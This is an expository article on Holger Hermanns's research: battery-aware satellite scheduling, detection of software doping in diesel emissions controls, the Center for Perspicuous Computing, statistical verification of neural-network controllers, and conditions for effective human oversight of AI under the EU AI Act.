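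The February result also shows that a calculated risk of 10⁻⁵⁰ is a poor measure of the risk to a real satellite. During that flight the measured voltage drifted away from the prediction, and GomSpace traced the drift to an error in the power figures it had supplied. The error happened to be on the safe side, but the calculation could not have detected it. With corrected figures, the drift in March was smaller. Nies and colleagues attributed the rest to deliberately cautious assumptions, such as that the satellite always took the longest possible time to turn.

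The satellite measured its load and battery voltage, and GomSpace recorded when it entered Safe Mode, but the charge levels and risks in the table are calculated. Voltage and charge are different quantities that tend to rise and fall together, so the comparison could show only whether their trends agreed. Three flights are also too few to test the probabilities. Nies and colleagues wrote that their plans had more experiments and fewer planning mistakes than manual ones, but they gave no figures for the manual plans.

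### From one satellite to many

Batteries also age, so a model that fits at launch gradually comes to overestimate the battery's capacity. In laboratory tests on the type of cell used in GomX-3, Nies and colleagues found that capacity fell slowly for about 130 full charging cycles, after which the loss per cycle increased up to fivefold.

The follow-up project, LEOpowver, addressed this by updating the battery model during the mission. It ran from March 2021 to August 2022 with a Proof of Concept grant, which the European Research Council gives to researchers who want to bring their results to market. Such a grant is worth €150,000, according to Saarland University's *Saarbrücken computer scientists to commercialize research on nano-satellites with EU funding*. The project aimed to develop software that could run whole groups of satellites automatically. Groups are harder to plan for because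 the satellites pass data to one another, and every transfer uses power on both the sender and the receiver.

The group worked with GOMX-4A and GOMX-4B, two GomSpace satellites launched in February 2018. They can communicate over distances of up to 4,500 km, according to Stock's conference talk *On the Automation, Optimization, and In-Orbit Validation of Intelligent Satellite Constellation Operations*. The satellites sent down their battery data whenever they passed over the ground station in Denmark. The software calculated a new plan from this data, and the operators uploaded it, according to Saarland Informatics Campus. A machine-learning program also used the measurements to correct the battery model on the ground.

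CORDIS's project report, *Power in Low Earth Orbit. Verified*, describes the orbital tests as successful and all objectives as achieved. Unlike the GomX-3 paper, it gives no calculated risks or measured voltages.

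## Emissions software, perspicuous computing and human oversight

In 2015 the public learned that carmakers had sold millions of diesel cars whose software cleaned the exhaust properly only during official tests. European law then relied on a single laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), in which a driver follows a fixed list of speeds for 1,180 seconds with the car on rollers. *On the road with RTLola* (Biewer, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2023) describes the cycle as very unnatural driving, with long stretches at constant speed and repeating patterns, so software could easily recognise it. In some Volkswagen cars, even small departures from the cycle raised emissions significantly.

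Hermanns, Gilles Barthe, Pedro D'Argenio and Bernd Finkbeiner treated the scandal as **software doping**, hidden program behaviour that serves the maker against the interest of the user or society. A printer that rejects a compatible ink cartridge from another brand is a milder case. Unlike a bug, doping is something the maker wants and so won't look for. The code is usually secret, so outsiders can only watch what the product does.

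### Robust cleanness

Hermanns and his colleagues first needed a testable definition. Under the simplest one in *Is your software on dope?* (2017), which he wrote with D'Argenio, Barthe, Finkbeiner and Sebastian Biewer, a printer is clean if it prints the same document in the same way with every compatible cartridge. This works only for inputs listed in advance. For a diesel car, those are the inputs of the official test, so a car that cheats on all other inputs still counts as clean. *Facets of Software Doping*, a 2016 conference paper, illustrates this problem with a toy controller that injects a cleaning fluid into the exhaust. The controller can behave correctly at the tested throttle positions, cheat at all others and still satisfy the definition.

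**Robust cleanness** closes this gap by also covering inputs close to the official ones. Let v(t) be the speed in the official cycle at second t, and w(t) the speed in some other drive. A contract sets two limits, κᵢ for the difference in speed and κₒ for the difference in emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx). The car is robustly clean if, for every drive w,

|w(t) − v(t)| ≤ κᵢ at every second t implies |NOx(w) − NOx(v)| ≤ κₒ.

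Suppose κᵢ is 15 km/h and κₒ is 180 mg/km. Where the cycle prescribes 50 km/h, the car may go at any speed from 35 to 65 km/h on the other drive. If it emits 100 mg/km on the official cycle, it may emit up to 280 mg/km on this drive. But if the driver reaches 66 km/h there for even one second, the contract no longer limits its emissions. The full definition also covers systems that can respond differently to the same input. For these, every possible output on one drive must have a close counterpart among the possible outputs on the other.

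One failed test shows that a car breaks the contract, but passing any number of tests cannot prove that it is clean, because the definition compares all the ways the car could respond and a tester sees only one response at a time.

### Tests on diesel cars

In *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns tried the method on a Nissan NV200 Evalia with a Renault diesel engine. The car lowers NOx emissions by feeding exhaust gas back into the engine through a software-controlled valve. This can reduce performance, so a manufacturer might be tempted to do less of it outside the official test. They put the car on rollers, attached a portable emissions meter and drove the official test cycle as a reference.

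They then drove two variations. In the first, the driver accelerated at 1.5 instead of 0.94 m/s² at four points. The second varied the official speed by up to 5 km/h in either direction, in a wave that repeated about every 13 seconds. No human can follow such a wave exactly, but both drives stayed within 15 km/h of the reference drive. The harder acceleration barely changed the NOx emissions, whereas the wave more than tripled them.

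The reference measurement is doubtful, because the car emitted 180 mg/km on the official cycle, where the legal laboratory limit was 80. Biewer and his co-authors noted that their result did not match the car's data sheet and suggested that the likely causes were missing calibration and the absence of a manufacturer's optimisations. Both variations used the same equipment, so comparing them is more informative than any single figure. The comparison shows that a small change in driving strongly affected emissions, but it does not explain why. An engine that handles unsteady speed badly would also fail, so evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the code.

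Choosing the variations by hand also relies on luck. In *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023), Biewer, Baum and colleagues instead used a program to search for drives that break the contract. The program starts from one drive, changes it at random and checks how close the result comes to a violation. It always keeps changes that bring the drive closer to a violation, and occasionally keeps others so that it doesn't get stuck.

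Such a search needs hundreds of drives, far too many to run with a real car. The group therefore predicted the emissions from recorded road trips in two Audi A6 diesels, one registered in 2020 and its successor from 2021. For each second of an imagined drive, the program used the average NOx emissions from all recorded moments with similar speed and acceleration.

| Car | Drive compared with the official cycle | NOx on official cycle (mg/km) | NOx on other drive (mg/km) | Allowed difference (mg/km) | Result | Basis |
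|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan NV200 | Harder acceleration | 180 | 204 | 180 | Pass | Measured |
| Nissan NV200 | Wave added to speed | 180 | 584 | 180 | Fail | Measured |
| Audi A6, 2020 | Worst drive found | 86 | 182 | 88 | Fail | Predicted |
| Audi A6, 2021 | Worst drive found | 9 | 11 | 40 | No violation found | Predicted |

The Audi results are much weaker evidence than the Nissan results. The group did not drive the generated cycles in a real car, but left that for future work. The prediction also uses only the car's current speed and acceleration, so it cannot represent software that recognises a test from the pattern of a whole drive.

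The verdicts also depend on the limits. For the Audis, the group adopted the margin European law allows for road tests, which was 88 mg/km above the laboratory limit for the older car and 40 mg/km for the newer one. The older Audi exceeded its reference by 96 mg/km, so it narrowly failed, but it would have passed with the 180 mg/km allowed for the Nissan. The Nissan exceeded its reference by 404 mg/km and would have failed under any of these limits.

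The test result also depends on how the tester measures distance. A driver who starts each acceleration five seconds late drives almost the same cycle, but when accelerating at 0.94 m/s², the car is about 17 km/h below the prescribed speed, outside the 15 km/h limit. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020) extends the definition so that a tester can match moments slightly shifted in time. It also warns that a badly chosen matching rule can let doped systems pass as clean.

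Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns suggested that carmakers could publish their limits so that buyers could compare models, or the authorities could set the limits instead. If a carmaker refuses to publish them, a tester can choose very generous limits, and a car that exceeds even those is still strongly suspect. In their abstract, they describe the purpose of the theory as "to enable attacking evil manufacturers".

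Europe has since replaced the old cycle with a less regular one and added tests on public roads. An official road test requires a portable meter costing about €250,000. Biewer, Finkbeiner, Hermanns and their colleagues built LolaDrives, an Android app that reads the car's own sensors through an adapter costing about €10. A valid road test must include town, country and motorway driving in roughly equal parts, and the app checks these conditions during the trip. In earlier work with the same kind of sensor data, researchers found excessive emissions from an Audi A7. But nobody has calibrated these sensors for such tests, and the maker decides which data the car makes available. Biewer and colleagues therefore say the app's results can legally serve only as indicators.

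### The Center for Perspicuous Computing

An owner can learn from a failed emissions test that something is wrong with the software, but not what it did or why. The Center for Perspicuous Computing (CPEC), which Hermanns initiated, works on software that can supply this information itself. "Perspicuous" means clearly expressed and easily understood. According to CPEC, present IT and AI systems have no built-in means to explain or justify their results. Its researchers want to build in such means for use while engineers design a system, while it runs, and when someone inspects it after a failure.

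The German Research Foundation (DFG) has funded the Center for Perspicuous Computing (CPEC) since January 2019 as Transregional Collaborative Research Centre 248. The founding partners in Saarbrücken and Dresden include Saarland University, TU Dresden, the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security. In December 2022, the DFG added about €13 million for a second period, €8 million for Saarbrücken and €5 million for Dresden, according to the centre's *CPEC Funding extended through 2026* (2022). The centre started four new projects and gave its programme a "societal dimension". Its new principal investigators included the psychologist Markus Langer and the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, who both later wrote with Hermanns about human oversight.

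Hermanns was CPEC's spokesperson from 2019 to 2024. Its members then elected Raimund Dachselt, a professor of multimedia technology in Dresden, who has led the centre since January 2025. TU Dresden calls Hermanns the vice spokesperson, while his own page at Saarland University says co-spokesperson. DFG's *Professor Dr.-Ing. Holger Hermanns* also lists him as head of three current CPEC projects:

- Composition and Abstraction with Explications
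- Supervision of Dynamic Dependable Systems
- Perspicuity and Societal Risk

On 26 November 2026, TU Dresden announced that the DFG had approved about €13 million for CPEC's third funding period, from 2027 to 2030 (*Für verständliche und kontrollierbare Softwaresysteme*, 2026). This period will be the last, because the DFG funds such centres for at most twelve years. CPEC now has about a hundred researchers, and its partners also include the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and researchers in Freiburg, Braunschweig and Vienna. The announcement names Dachselt as spokesperson and lists no office for Hermanns.

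### Hermanns's public statements

In *Collaborative Research Center on Perspicuous Computing receives another double-digit million amount*, a Saarland Informatics Campus press release about the second funding period, Hermanns explained why he thinks this research matters. He said that software is often a "black box", partly because its contents are the maker's intellectual property. He expected AI to decide who gets a job or a loan and what people pay for health insurance. He left open whether such a world is desirable, but said it was certainly undesirable to be "at the mercy of the decisions of these systems" without being able to understand them and intervene when they are wrong.

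He also connected understanding software with liability, since someone has to be able to tell who is responsible for a malfunction. He concluded that "only by fully understanding complex software systems can there be digitally empowered citizens".

That demand is hard to meet literally, since few people fully understand even a washing machine. The doping tests suggest a more modest aim, because they let a car owner check emissions without understanding the engine software.

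In his biography for Academia Europaea, Hermanns supports "proactive algorithmic accountability" but does not define it. The proposal that makers publish limits anyone can test would fit the phrase, since it makes them answerable before a scandal breaks.

### Neural networks as controllers

Even the maker of a neural network may not understand it, because its behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training, and an engineer cannot read rules off them. Hermanns and four co-authors, including the Saarland professor Jörg Hoffmann, developed Deep Statistical Model Checking for networks that choose a machine's actions.

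*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes the method. The engineer writes a model of the machine's surroundings that includes chance events but doesn't specify which actions the machine takes. The network then chooses the actions, much as a scheduler does in an Interactive Markov Chain. A program simulates many runs and counts how often something goes wrong.

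Estimating a crash probability to within ε, with at most a δ chance of a larger error, requires no more than ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent runs. For one percentage point and a 5% chance of a larger error, that is 18,445 runs, however many states the model has, so the method avoids the state-space explosion. However, a very rare failure may never appear in the runs, and the result is an estimate rather than a proof.

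The co-authors tested the method on Racetrack, a simplified driving task in which a car has to reach the goal in as few steps as possible without hitting a wall. The engineer can treat the network as a black box but needs a formal model of its surroundings, which is easy to build for a racetrack on a grid but hard for a city street. The method measures how often the network fails but does not show why.

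### Checking decisions about people

Hermanns's group also adapted its doping test to software that judges people. Biewer and colleagues imagined a university where a program scores doctoral applicants from their grades, a test result and the ranking of their last university. An employee called Unica must notice unfair scores but cannot check every case by hand.

Here too, similar inputs should produce similar outputs. Instead of two fixed limits, the group used a function f that gives the largest acceptable difference in score for each difference between applicants. When the program scores an applicant, a monitor searches for similar imaginary applicants whom the program would treat very differently. For example, f may allow a difference of 5 points for a tiny difference in grades. If an applicant gets 62 points and an almost identical imaginary one gets 75, the monitor alerts Unica.

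Choosing the distances is harder here than for cars, where one speed can be subtracted from another, because the distance between two applicants depends on which differences ought to count. The monitor can detect only unfairness that the scoring program introduces. If a grade already reflects unfair treatment at school and the program handles it consistently, the monitor will not detect the unfairness. There may also be a good reason for an unequal score, so the group leaves the decision to Unica.

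### Effective human oversight

A person like Unica helps only if she can do something useful with the warning. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, those that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. As of July 2025, most of its provisions were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

While the EU was completing the Act, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked what makes oversight effective. They took its main purpose to be reducing risk and gave four conditions for the person in charge:

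- **Causal power:** she can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to see a risk and choose a remedy. She does not need perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone watching a fleet of driverless cars may find the work so dull that nobody could stay attentive.
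- **Fitting intentions:** she actually wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and her co-authors argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible, and they sum this up in the slogan "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". An overseer who understands a danger, could stop it and chooses not to is responsible but ineffective. The account also protects overseers from becoming scapegoats. If Unica's employer gives her ten seconds per applicant and no information about the scoring, she can hardly be responsible for the errors she misses.

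The group compared its conditions with Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, and considered its own more general and more useful in practice. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) later applied the conditions to the design of overseers' screens and tasks. It adds that designers cannot prevent overseers from having bad intentions but may be able to encourage good ones by making the work satisfying.

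A serious objection is that people may be poor overseers even with help. Sterz and colleagues report that critics cite evidence of people often accepting a machine's wrong answers and at other times overriding its correct ones. Training overseers or showing them how confident the system is has had inconsistent effects. Organisations also often buy such systems because they expect them to make better decisions than the experts who then have to supervise them.

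Sterz and colleagues call the evidence mixed and reply that human operators have caught machine errors in relevant cases. They also cite experiments in which a machine offers a short list of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. A person chooses from the list unless it has only one entry, in which case that answer is used automatically. On certain tasks, this led to more accurate decisions than letting the person choose freely.

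These experiments improved decisions by narrowing the person's choice, however, so they don't clearly support the case for explanation. Sterz and colleagues say only that explanations could "arguably" improve an overseer's knowledge. Biewer and his co-authors had conceded in 2023 that it is often unclear how explanation methods are supposed to achieve their aims. CPEC's premise that understanding leads to better control is therefore plausible but still needs testing for each task.

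Researchers from 11 countries also discussed human oversight of AI at a Schloss Dagstuhl seminar from 29 June to 4 July 2025. According to the centre's statement, *Lässt sich KI beaufsichtigen?* (2025), they agreed that effective oversight is possible but by no means trivial. They discussed how to avoid situations in which agreeing with the AI takes much less effort than justifying a different decision. The statement lists Langer and Johann Laux of Oxford, not Hermanns, as the contacts for the seminar's content.

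*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe, and also counts the risks that human intervention adds. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and an overseer corrects 60 of them but also overturns 80 correct decisions. The total rises to 120 errors. This can happen even when the overseer has a working stop button, good information and good intentions. The Dagstuhl seminar listed how to measure the success of oversight, especially in protecting fundamental rights, as one of the problems for future research.
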